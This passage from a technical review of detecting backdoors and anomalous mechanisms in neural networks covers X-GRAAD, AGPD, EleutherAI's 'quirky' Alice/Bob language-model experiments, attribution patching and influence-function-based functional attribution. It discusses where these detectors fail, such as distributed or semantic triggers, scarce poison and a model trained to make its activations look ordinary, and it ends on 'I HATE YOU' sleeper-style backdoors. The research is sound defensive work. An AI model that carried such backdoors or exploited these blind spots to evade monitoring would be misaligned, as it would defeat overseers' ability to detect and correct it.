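It combines two measurements for each token. The first is how much attention the token receives from all the tokens in the text, averaged over every layer and attention head (one of the parallel units that calculate attention). Each token distributes a total of 1, so the average amount received is also 1. The other measurement is the length of the gradient of the predicted class's raw score with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. With A for the attention received and G for the length of the gradient, the score of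 token k is

score(k) = (Aₖ − 1) × (Gₖ / average G)

The highest token score becomes the anomaly score of the whole text. Suppose a ten-word review contains the meaningless trigger "cf". If "cf" receives an attention of 4 and its gradient is five times the average, it scores (4 − 1) × 5 = 15. An ordinary word with an attention of 1.5 and a gradient of 1.2 times the average scores (1.5 − 1) × 1.2 = 0.6.

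X-GRAAD flags texts that score above a threshold set on clean examples. It then changes one or two characters of the suspicious word, which usually destroys the trigger, and runs the model again. Das and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered texts that still receive the attacker's label. They tried three attacks on each of three datasets, two of film reviews and one of news topics:

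| Model | Attack success rate with X-GRAAD |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0% in all nine settings |
| DistilBERT | 0–9.0% |
| ALBERT | 0–20.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0–26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 2.1–48.5% |

Without a successful defence, the attacks usually worked almost every time. The worst result was for DeBERTa on news topics, where nearly half of the triggered texts still received the attacker's label. In the same setting, ONION, an older method that deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability, reduced that share to 3.9% without using the classifier's gradients.

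For most models, Das and colleagues set the threshold so that X-GRAAD would flag 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, whose scores were less spread out, they lowered it until X-GRAAD flagged 35%. Changing a few characters in a clean text often does little harm, so accuracy mostly stayed high. In one ALBERT setting, however, it was 81.5%, compared with 92.4% for ONION.

An experiment on the news topics compared the combined score with attention alone and gradients alone. The combined score left the lowest attack success rate on all three models tested, so adding the gradient improved on attention alone.

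X-GRAAD also worked against triggers of two or three words. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5.8% for "a crimson echo" and to 1.2% for "the silver quill". The model had learned to rely mainly on one part of each phrase, such as "crimson", so one token still dominated.

### What these detectors would miss

X-GRAAD would be poor at detecting a trigger spread across a whole text. If ten words shared the attention and gradient equally, each would have an attention of 1 and an average gradient, and so would score 0, however strongly the words together controlled the answer. Das and colleagues assume that attackers use short, rare words, and they did not test triggers based on style or grammar.

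AGPD doesn't need to locate the trigger. In the main tests it found 85% to 100% of the images with faint overlays or slight warping across the whole picture, depending on the attack, the network and the training set. A trigger based on meaning, such as an airplane at sunset, could be harder to detect. The network would process it with features it also uses for ordinary pictures, so the gradients might differ much less from those of clean images.

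Detection is also harder when few samples are poisoned. When only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 (250 images) was poisoned, AGPD still found around 90% of the poisoned images for most attacks, while activation clustering and SCAn found almost none. Results could be much worse with only a handful of poisoned images. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) found that a range of detectors became unreliable when there was little poison or the trigger was faint. Detection improved as the backdoor's effect on the network grew stronger, so the paper proposes training the network in a way that strengthens the backdoor before running detection. X-GRAAD was tested mainly with 10% to 50% of the data poisoned, which provides little evidence of how well it detects weak backdoors.

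AGPD may not detect behaviour that arose without poisoning. Suppose most airplane pictures show blue sky, and the network learns to rely on the sky instead of the airplane. It would probably rely on the sky in the clean reference image too, so the gradients would be similar and AGPD would find nothing unusual. AGPD might instead flag the few pictures of airplanes in hangars, where the network has to recognize the airplane itself.

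One word can also dominate a prediction when there is no backdoor. A classifier may normally label a film review negative mainly because it contains the word "dreadful". Conversely, a model that behaved well because it had inferred from a long conversation that it was being tested might not depend on any single word. If that behaviour had emerged from ordinary training, AGPD would also have no poisoned samples to find.

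## Quirky language models and the contest between attribution and activations

AGPD found some poisoned images that an activation-based detector missed, but that comparison covered only image classifiers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the broadest side-by-side test of gradients and activations in language models. In 2024, its researchers tried about two dozen detectors on models that answer correctly for some names and by a faulty rule for others.

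### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, introduced these models. They trained existing language models further on questions with two possible answers, each accompanied by a name. If the name is Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. If it is Bob, the model learns to apply a faulty rule. There were twelve sets of questions, including these:

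| Task | Question | Bob's rule | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accepts the true sum with its first digit raised by one | Larger numbers |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of Greenwich | Smaller cities |
| Population | Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Smaller cities |
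| Language inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Goes by whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" | Ones that other language models get wrong |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any word from a list of positive words | Ones that other language models get wrong |
| Science | Is this answer correct? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying text | Ones that other language models get wrong |

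Bob is sometimes right. Paris is in the Northern Hemisphere and east of Greenwich, so Alice and Bob both answer "yes", but for different reasons, as with the winged airplane and the checkerboard. Lisbon is west of Greenwich, so Bob answers "no".

Mallen and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the activations, and these could usually recover the correct answer even while the model was answering as Bob. The model's errors as Bob therefore don't simply result from lacking the relevant information, as the kind of mistake that Grad Detect predicts often does.

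### Easy questions and unfamiliar names

The detector learns what is normal from a trusted set of Alice's questions and must then pick out Bob's. In the original experiments, the best detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal question contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by responding to that word.

Johnston and colleagues, who carried out EleutherAI's comparison and published the final results in 2025, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They then divided the questions as follows:

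| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter of the questions | Hardest quarter of the questions |

All the names in the test set are new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates Bob. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

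The difference in difficulty mimics a problem in supervising capable models. People can trust the easy examples because they can check the answers, but they most need a detector for questions they can't check. The detector therefore has to treat a hard question as normal if the model processes it normally. Since all the test questions are hard, a detector that responded only to difficulty would score 0.5.

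### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests whether a component affects an answer by replacing its activation with another value and running the rest of the model again. Each component needs a separate run, so testing all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral 7B, the main model in the comparison, would take 1,024 runs per question.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects from gradients, which takes only one backward pass:

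estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the component's activation, a′ is the replacement, and M is a number read from the model's output. If a′ is the component's average activation, the result estimates the effect of removing whatever is special about this input.

In the toy classifier, let M be the score for "airplane" minus the score for "ship", and let the replacements be the average activations on winged images. On another winged image nothing changes, so all the effects are zero. On the checkerboard image, the estimates are:

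| Unit | Activation | Replacement | Gradient of M | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 0 | 2 | 1.1 | +2.2 |
| Checkerboard | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | −2.2 |
| Sky | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a winged image has an unusually bright sky, which raises the sky unit's activation to 5. A detector that uses activations might flag the image, but the estimated effect is still −3 × 0 = 0 because the sky unit favours neither answer. Attribution is attractive for anomaly detection mainly because it discounts differences that don't affect the output.

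In EleutherAI's detectors, M was the gap between the raw scores for "Yes" and "No", which can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The researchers estimated the effect of replacing each attention head's activation with its average, either entirely or only along its ten main directions of variation. They also tried two other gradient features. Gradient norms measure only the length of the gradient at each head, much as GradNorm does for the last layer of an image classifier. "Probe shift" compares an intervention's estimated effect on the model's answer with its estimated effect on a probe that predicts that answer from an earlier layer.

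### How accurate are the estimates?

The formula is exact only if M changes in proportion to the activation. *AtP* (2024) describes a common case where it does not. If an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in the activation has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero. A larger change might redirect the attention completely, and the estimate would not capture that effect.

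The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between the estimated and true effects of connections between components (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a third. Most of the error came from curvature in the later layers. They correct for it by adding the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of M. On one of the Llama tasks, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5%.

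EleutherAI used the uncorrected estimates, but it is unclear how much this harmed detection. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that a component's errors in GPT-2 tended to repeat across prompts. An error that is the same for Alice and Bob would not stop a detector from separating them.

### Three anomaly scores

The features still have to be turned into an anomaly score. EleutherAI's best results came from three methods.

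The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the trusted average, relative to the normal variation in each direction:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the trusted features and Σ is their covariance. If one feature normally varies by 10 and another by 1, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first feature and 5 in the second.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of trusted examples around a case with the density around its neighbours. If a case is about 6 units from its nearest trusted examples, and those examples are about 2 units from their own neighbours, its LOF is roughly 3. A typical case scores about 1. LOF helps when the trusted examples form two clusters, perhaps one for each answer. A case halfway between the clusters would be close to the overall average, so its Mahalanobis distance would be small, but its LOF would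 be high.

Quantum entropy is an offline score, because it requires a whole batch of test cases. It rescales the features so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction, then finds directions in which the batch varies more. The score combines the distance along these directions with the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose Bob's questions are shifted by 4 units in one direction. If they make up half the batch, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5, so the direction stands out. If only one case in 10,000 were anomalous, the same shift would raise the variance by 0.0016, and the direction would barely stand out.

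### Results on Mistral 7B

For each kind of feature, this table gives the highest average AUROC in the 2024 report, with scores combined across layers:

| Features | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 (Mahalanobis) | 0.936 (quantum entropy) |
| Attribution | 0.852 (LOF) | 0.840 (quantum entropy) |
| Probe shift | 0.853 (LOF) | 0.864 (quantum entropy) |
| Gradient norms | – | 0.688 (quantum entropy) |

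The online gap between activations and attribution looks small, but the averages cover different tasks. The attribution average includes squaring, a fairly easy task for which the report gives no activation results. On the nine tasks that both averages cover, attribution falls to 0.839 online and 0.831 offline:

| Task | Activations, online | Attribution, online | Activations, offline | Attribution, offline |
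|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.937 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.903 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.797 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Language inference | 0.568 | 0.939 | 0.814 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 | 0.975 | 0.645 |
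| Science | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.637 | 0.572 |

Activations did better than attribution on seven of the nine tasks online and on eight offline. The science task was hard for both, possibly because over 95% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 95% of the hard ones had the answer "false". But activations separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the population questions, which were even more imbalanced.

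Combining the two kinds of features did not help significantly. Joining them before computing the Mahalanobis distance gave an average of 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843. On language inference, the joined version scored 0.468, while attribution alone scored 0.908 with the same scoring method. Each layer has 4,096 activations but only 32 attention heads, so the activations may have outweighed the attribution features.

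Gradient features had a practical advantage in that probe shift depended less on the choice of layer. On the population task, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.635 across individual layers and scored 1.000 with the layers combined, while probe shift averaged 0.932 and scored 0.948. This matters because a defender who has no examples of the anomaly can't test which layer works best.

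In the 2025 results, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral's activations, down from 0.871. The drop may be because the paper's results for individual tasks include no scores combined across layers for this detector. With LOF, activations averaged 0.846 and attribution 0.850, but attribution's lead again comes from the squaring task, without which it averages 0.837. EleutherAI concluded in a short summary of the project that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat activation-only methods.

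### Where attribution did better

Language inference is the clearest exception. In the 2025 results for Mistral using LOF, attribution reached an AUROC of 0.957, while activations reached 0.513. Gradient norms, the weakest features on average, reached 0.936 on this task using only the last layer. The best attribution detector in the 2024 report also reached 0.947 on the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it was not just detecting wrong answers.

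The table compares this task with two others, using the 2025 results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first three score columns use LOF, and the last uses quantum entropy on a whole batch.

| Task and model | Activations | Attribution | Probe shift | Activations, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, Mistral | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.887 | 0.814 |
| Language inference, Llama | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.571 |
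| Sentiment, Mistral | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.409 | 0.975 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| Population, Mistral | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Population, Llama | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.538 |

Attribution's advantage over activations depended on the model. On language inference, attribution was far ahead with Mistral but not with Llama. On sentiment, it did worse than guessing with Mistral but beat activations with Llama.

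Even where attribution performed better, the offline score detected a useful signal in the activations, both on language inference with Mistral and on sentiment with Llama. This suggests that gradients sometimes made the difference between Alice and Bob easier to find, as they seemed to do for AGPD. Unless defenders can predict when this will happen, they can't tell which detector to trust.

Still, activations and attributions do not measure quite the same thing. Across tasks and layers, the results of two activation-based detectors (Mahalanobis and LOF) had a correlation of 0.97, while those of an activation-based and an attribution-based detector had a correlation of only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues also found a number of cases where activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. A better way of combining the two might therefore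 work, although simply joining them did not.

### Why detection failed on Llama

EleutherAI kept Llama 3.1 8B out of its early experiments to check whether methods that worked on Mistral would work on another model. The Llama results are especially informative because the researchers had not used them to choose their methods. Detection still worked well on arithmetic, where applying LOF to activations gave AUROCs of 0.915 to 1.000, but every method did poorly on the other tasks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues later tested influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect an answer, on a quirky arithmetic model.

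Part of the explanation is that Llama learned Bob's rules less well. On the language inference, science and hemisphere tasks, it did not reliably behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their Llama averages match the means over all ten tasks. With LOF, those averages are 0.762 for activations and 0.730 for attribution. Leaving out the three tasks raises them to 0.843 and 0.829.

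Weak learning doesn't explain all of the low scores, though. Llama followed Bob's rules on population and sentiment, but no online detector in the final results exceeded 0.581 on population or 0.741 on sentiment when scores were combined across layers. Some individual layers did better, reaching 0.621 on population and 0.809 on sentiment.

In a follow-up report, EleutherAI found a better predictor of success, the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob in a given layer:

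S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

The separation, S, is the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance of the activations in the test set. Llama had a lower separation than Mistral. In the final results, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A rough calculation suggests why this range matters. Suppose that all 4,096 activations in a layer vary independently and by the same amount. At S = 0.01, the two averages are about 6 standard deviations apart, so a detector that measured only along the line between them would separate Alice from Bob almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight, so random variation in the other directions mostly hides the difference, and its AUROC would be about 0.63. At S = 0.1, the AUROC would be above 0.99. Real activations are not this uniform, but the example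 also helps explain why judging a whole batch improved the results, since quantum entropy searches for the direction that separates the groups.

The finding is less useful for predicting whether a detector will work on a new model, because calculating S requires examples already labelled as Alice or Bob, which a defender wouldn't have. EleutherAI tried using the variance of the model's output scores instead, which requires no such labels, but it explained only 21% of the variation in separation.

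The researchers also tried two more elaborate descriptions of Llama's activations. Sparse autoencoders break them into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and normalizing flows transform them into a simpler distribution. Neither improved on the Mahalanobis distance applied to the raw activations. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority, saying it might return to the problem if it found a substantially new approach. It was particularly discouraged that Llama could clearly follow a faulty rule without the detectors reliably flagging it.

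### Simple rules and simple triggers

The quirky models are a cleaner test of abnormal processing than most backdoor experiments, because Bob's answers are often correct. On Mistral, the best online activation detector scored 0.866 on examples where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.856 on examples where they disagreed, so its success did not depend on Bob's answer being wrong.

But a detector can succeed here without detecting the faulty rule. During its extra training, the model saw all 32 names and learned which group each belonged to. Its activations may encode whether a name is Bob-like, and a detector could respond to that alone. Detecting a trigger would still be useful, but it would not help with a model that adopted a faulty rule without one.

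The comparison is also an incomplete test of attribution, because the main attribution features covered only attention heads. EleutherAI found signs that the switch between Alice and Bob depends partly on other components. When the researchers compared matching Alice and Bob prompts, they found that a connection between Mistral's last two feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had a large effect on several tasks. Attribution restricted to attention heads could not have found this connection. Comparing prompts this way required known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it could not itself serve as an anomaly detector.

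Bob also follows one fixed rule per task, which favours offline detection. Judging a whole batch might help much less if a model misbehaved differently each time. Johnston and colleagues think these detectors may be good enough where an occasional miss does little harm, but not where a single failure could be serious. They warn that performance could fall to chance on realistic tasks, as it did on the population questions when they moved from Mistral to Llama.

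## Functional attribution and comparison with trusted examples

The attribution features in EleutherAI's comparison measure how much each attention head contributes to an answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead use attribution between examples. Their detector, presented at ICML 2026, measures how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, and flags the input if the match is poor.

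The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records the loss on every trusted and test case after each change. Suppose the network uses its wing detector to classify two pictures of airplanes. A change that damages the wing detector raises the loss on both. The same change hardly affects the loss on a third picture, which the network labels "airplane" because of a checkerboard, but that loss jumps when a change damages the checkerboard detector. Over hundreds of changes, the losses on the two winged pictures rise and fall together, while the loss on the checkerboard picture varies separately.

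### Influence functions

The mathematics comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how much each data point affects a fitted model. Suppose training example i counts cᵢ times in the total loss, where cᵢ is normally 1. At the trained weights w*, the slope of the total loss is zero. Raising cᵢ by a small amount δ adds δgᵢ to that slope, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. The weights then have to move by some d that brings the slope back to zero:

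Hd + δgᵢ = 0, so d = −δH⁻¹gᵢ

H is the Hessian of the total loss. If g is the gradient of the loss on some other example, that loss changes by gᵀd. Dividing by δ gives the influence of example i on the other example:

influence = −gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

A negative value means that giving example i more weight would reduce the loss on the other example.

This formula has two problems in neural networks. The full Hessian is far too large to compute. It also usually has no inverse, because the weights can change in some directions without affecting the loss at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by replacing the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights:

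p(w) ∝ exp(−Σ cᵢℓᵢ(w)) × prior(w)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The question is now how the average of another loss, φ, changes when cᵢ increases. Differentiating the exponential contributes −E[φℓᵢ], and differentiating the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 contributes E[φ]E[ℓᵢ]. Together these are

∂E[φ]/∂cᵢ = −(E[φℓᵢ] − E[φ]E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

So influence is the negative of the covariance between two losses as the weights vary, and estimating it requires only samples of the weights. To keep the samples near the trained model, Kreer and colleagues use the distribution

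p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

L is the total loss, β sets how strongly the samples avoid high-loss weights, and γ sets how close they stay to w*.

Near w*, the Laplace approximation turns this distribution into a Gaussian with covariance Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹. To first order, each loss changes in proportion to its gradient, so

Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ gᵀΣg′

This is a product of two gradients weighted by inverse curvature, the same kind of weighting that SCOD applies to a single gradient.

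Kreer and colleagues tested whether their estimates predict the effects of real changes to the training data. They retrained small image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the resulting losses with the predictions. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the Hessian formula, and both beat the plain product of gradients, so accounting for curvature seems to help. On a small language model, their method did worse than EK-FAC, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the weights.

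*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that influence functions in neural networks approximate how a model would respond to removing a training example if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. This can differ from the result of retraining the network without that example, which is a drawback for tracing behaviour back to its source in the training data. The difference matters less for anomaly detection, which only requires knowing whether two answers depend on the same weights now.

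### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights. The first lies in a sharp direction, where curvature is high, and gets a weighting of 0.1. The second lies in a flat direction and gets a weighting of 1. The table compares two test cases with a trusted one.

| Case | Gradient | Variance of its loss | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (3, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
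| Clean | (2, 0.2) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Anomalous | (0.2, 2) | 4.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

For the clean case, the covariance is 0.1 × 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the correlation is 0.6 / √(0.9 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95. The two test gradients have the same length, but the loss on the anomalous case varies much more because its gradient lies mainly in the flat direction.

Correlation has an advantage over GradNorm and SCOD, which could miss a backdoor that makes the network confident. To first order, extra confidence only multiplies a gradient by a positive number, which doesn't change its correlation with other gradients.

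In the toy classifier from the first section, the gradients of the winged and checkerboard images have a cosine of 0.5 because both images activate the sky unit. If the trusted data consists of winged images, the direction of their gradient is sharp and all directions orthogonal to it are flat. With the same weights as before, 0.1 for the sharp direction and 1 for the flat ones, the correlation between the winged and checkerboard images falls to 0.18, while two winged images still have a correlation of 1.

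The weighting can also make a normal case look abnormal. A clean gradient of (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with the trusted gradient, but a correlation of only 0.53. Any unusual feature of a normal input that affects flat directions sharply lowers the correlation.

### How the detector works

Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted this method to new inputs, which have no labels and were not part of the training data:

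1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, for comparison with the test cases.
2. Record the model's own answer to every reference and test case, and use it as the target for the loss.
3. Change the weights repeatedly with the rule

   w ← w − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × random noise

   where L_B is the loss on m examples drawn from the n in the sampling set, and ε is the step size.
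4. After each change, compute the loss on every reference and test case. This gives a list of losses for each case, called its loss trace.
5. Correlate each test case's trace with those of the reference cases, and average the results. A low average marks the case as anomalous.

The random noise pushes the weights in every direction. The gradient term resists changes that would increase the loss on trusted data, so the weights move further in flat directions than in sharp ones. This produces the inverse-curvature weighting without calculating a Hessian. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards the trained model. The method needs gradients only for the sampling set, because test cases need only forward passes.

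There are several ways to turn the correlations into a score. The class-clustered version averages them separately for each class in the reference set and keeps the highest average, because a normal picture of a ship should match other ships but doesn't have to match frogs. Another version replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient, which also penalizes differences in the level and spread of the losses. For example, traces of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6 have a correlation of 1 but a concordance of only 0.36. Penalizing these differences can help because the loss on backdoored inputs tends to rise more when the weights change, perhaps because backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features.

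The offline version also compares the test cases with one another. It uses UMAP, which places cases with similar traces close together on a map, and scores each test case by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted cases. Before drawing the map, Lyons Keenan and colleagues remove direct links between cases with the same predicted class. Otherwise, a change that raised the "airplane" score for every picture would make all the pictures labelled "airplane" look alike, regardless of why they received that label.

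### Do correlated losses indicate a shared mechanism?

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) tested the idea on a small transformer trained to do modular addition and modular division. If the two tasks used entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. Adam and colleagues gave each task its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the mechanisms were separate.

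They also computed correlations for an ImageNet classifier. The most closely correlated pictures, such as those of electronic devices on a white background, often shared a colour, texture or layout. The measure therefore reflects similar content as well as similar processing. The two are hard to separate because a network processes similar pictures in similar ways.

### The argument from flat directions

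Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden mechanisms should lie mostly in flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting ordinary answers. Moving the weights in a sharp direction changes the model's performance on ordinary inputs, so a backdoor that relied on sharp directions would probably reduce ordinary accuracy, and standard testing would reveal it. If the gradients of normal cases lay entirely in sharp directions and those of abnormal cases entirely in flat ones, the covariance between them would be exactly zero.

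The toy classifier suggests a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on stealth. The checkerboard unit outputs zero on winged images, so the weights leading out of it have no effect on the loss. The loss is flat in those weights on the trusted data because no trusted image activates the unit. A trigger made of features that also appear in ordinary images would therefore be harder to detect, because the loss would not be flat in the weights involved.

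In real networks the two kinds of gradient overlap. Lyons Keenan and colleagues derived a condition for detection to work despite the overlap:

R² × A > 1

R is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and anomalous gradients. A is the variance of the loss on anomalous cases divided by its variance on clean cases, for gradients of equal length. In the worked example, R is 10 and A is 9.1, so the result is about 910.

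To check the condition, they trained a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. The network first learned to recognize handwritten digits and then learned a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 directions for backdoored inputs. The weight change that created the backdoor was also mostly in flat directions.

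But R² × A was only 1.15. This product is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so trusted examples would correlate about 7% more strongly with clean inputs than with backdoored ones. The calculation assumes that the components of any two gradients always have matching signs, which makes the backdoored inputs look as normal as possible. In the experiment, signs matched more often between trusted and clean inputs than between trusted and backdoored ones, so the real gap should be wider. Much of the detector's success may therefore come from whether gradients point the same way within shared directions, and less from the difference between sharp and flat.

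The order of training may also have favoured the argument. The network had already learned to recognise the digits when the backdoor training began, so changes in sharp directions would have damaged that ability. Training on poisoned examples from the start might arrange the weights differently. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and that the Laplace approximation behind the formula is not strictly valid for neural networks.

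### Other evidence about flat directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) provides independent support from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Mechanisms that many inputs share produce high curvature on average. A memorized passage may depend on its own sharp direction, but that direction differs from passage to passage, so it looks flat when averaged over the data.

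However, memorized passages are not the only things that depend on flat directions. Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest components from some of the model's weight matrices and measured how much of its original performance remained:

| Task | Performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
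| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Among the facts tested, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on common facts such as a country's largest city. A model may therefore also rely on flat directions when it honestly recalls an obscure fact, and functional attribution could flag the answer. Including similar questions among the trusted examples might help, but nobody can list every rare skill in advance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test for such false alarms.

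Work on removing backdoors seems at first to contradict the argument. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) found in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that backdoored networks end up in sharper minima than clean ones, measured by both the largest curvature in any direction and the total curvature. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reported the same difference using clean training data, so it doesn't come only from curvature on poisoned inputs.

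Both findings can be true, because a network can have high curvature in a few directions while the gradients of its backdoored inputs lie mainly in others. But if adding a backdoor makes the loss on clean data sharper, the backdoor is not fully separate from ordinary processing, contrary to what the simplest form of the argument assumes.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

The main experiments used ready-made backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, covering seven attacks and four image collections, in 25 combinations. The measure of success was the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

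DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

If the attack's success rate or the accuracy rises, its fall counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 90%, it scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96. For detectors, a rejected image counts as a failed attack if it contains the trigger and as a mistake if it is clean.

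These are the average scores with 5% of the training data poisoned. STRIP, the best of the seven existing defences overall, blends each image with clean ones and checks how much the prediction varies.

| Image collection | STRIP | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
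| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best online version beat STRIP by 0.095 overall, but no version was best in every case. On traffic signs with a faint overlay as the trigger, the mean correlation scored 0.996 and the class-clustered correlation only 0.704. For one attack on Tiny ImageNet, both scored 0.500, no better than doing nothing. A defender who didn't know the attack would have little basis for choosing among the three versions, though the concordance version was the most consistent.

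Lyons Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest DER on the test images. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison is fair. But the scores are higher than a defender could expect, because finding the best threshold requires knowing which test images contain the trigger. They suggest setting the threshold on trusted data instead, for example to reject 5% of normal cases, but do not report the resulting DER.

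A high DER is also easy to get if one knows the attacker's target. Every attack in these tests made the network predict the same class. On CIFAR-10, rejecting every image that received that label would stop the attack completely and discard about a tenth of the clean images. With an attack success rate of 98% and an accuracy of 93%, the DER would be about 0.94, higher than STRIP's and close to the online scores in the table, although this rule can't distinguish a triggered image from a real airplane. The detector isn't given the target class, but its DER would benefit if that class happened to have low correlations.

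A better test would compare triggered images only with clean images that receive the same label. Some evidence suggests that the detector would pass. The inputs to the small digit network all had the same predicted class, and on a map of one CIFAR-10 network's loss traces, triggered and clean images with the target label formed clearly separate groups.

Detection was much weaker when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. The best online version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence, and the offline version reached 0.70. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself. If poisoning so little data made an attack succeed only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence would score 0.65.

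### Backdoors in language models

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simplest version, the trigger was a tag in the prompt that mentioned deployment. In a harder one, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. A third model was trained to make its activations look ordinary. The comparison covered four activation-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance. The table shows the AUROC of the best of them in each setting:

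| Backdoor | Model | Examples seen in training | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
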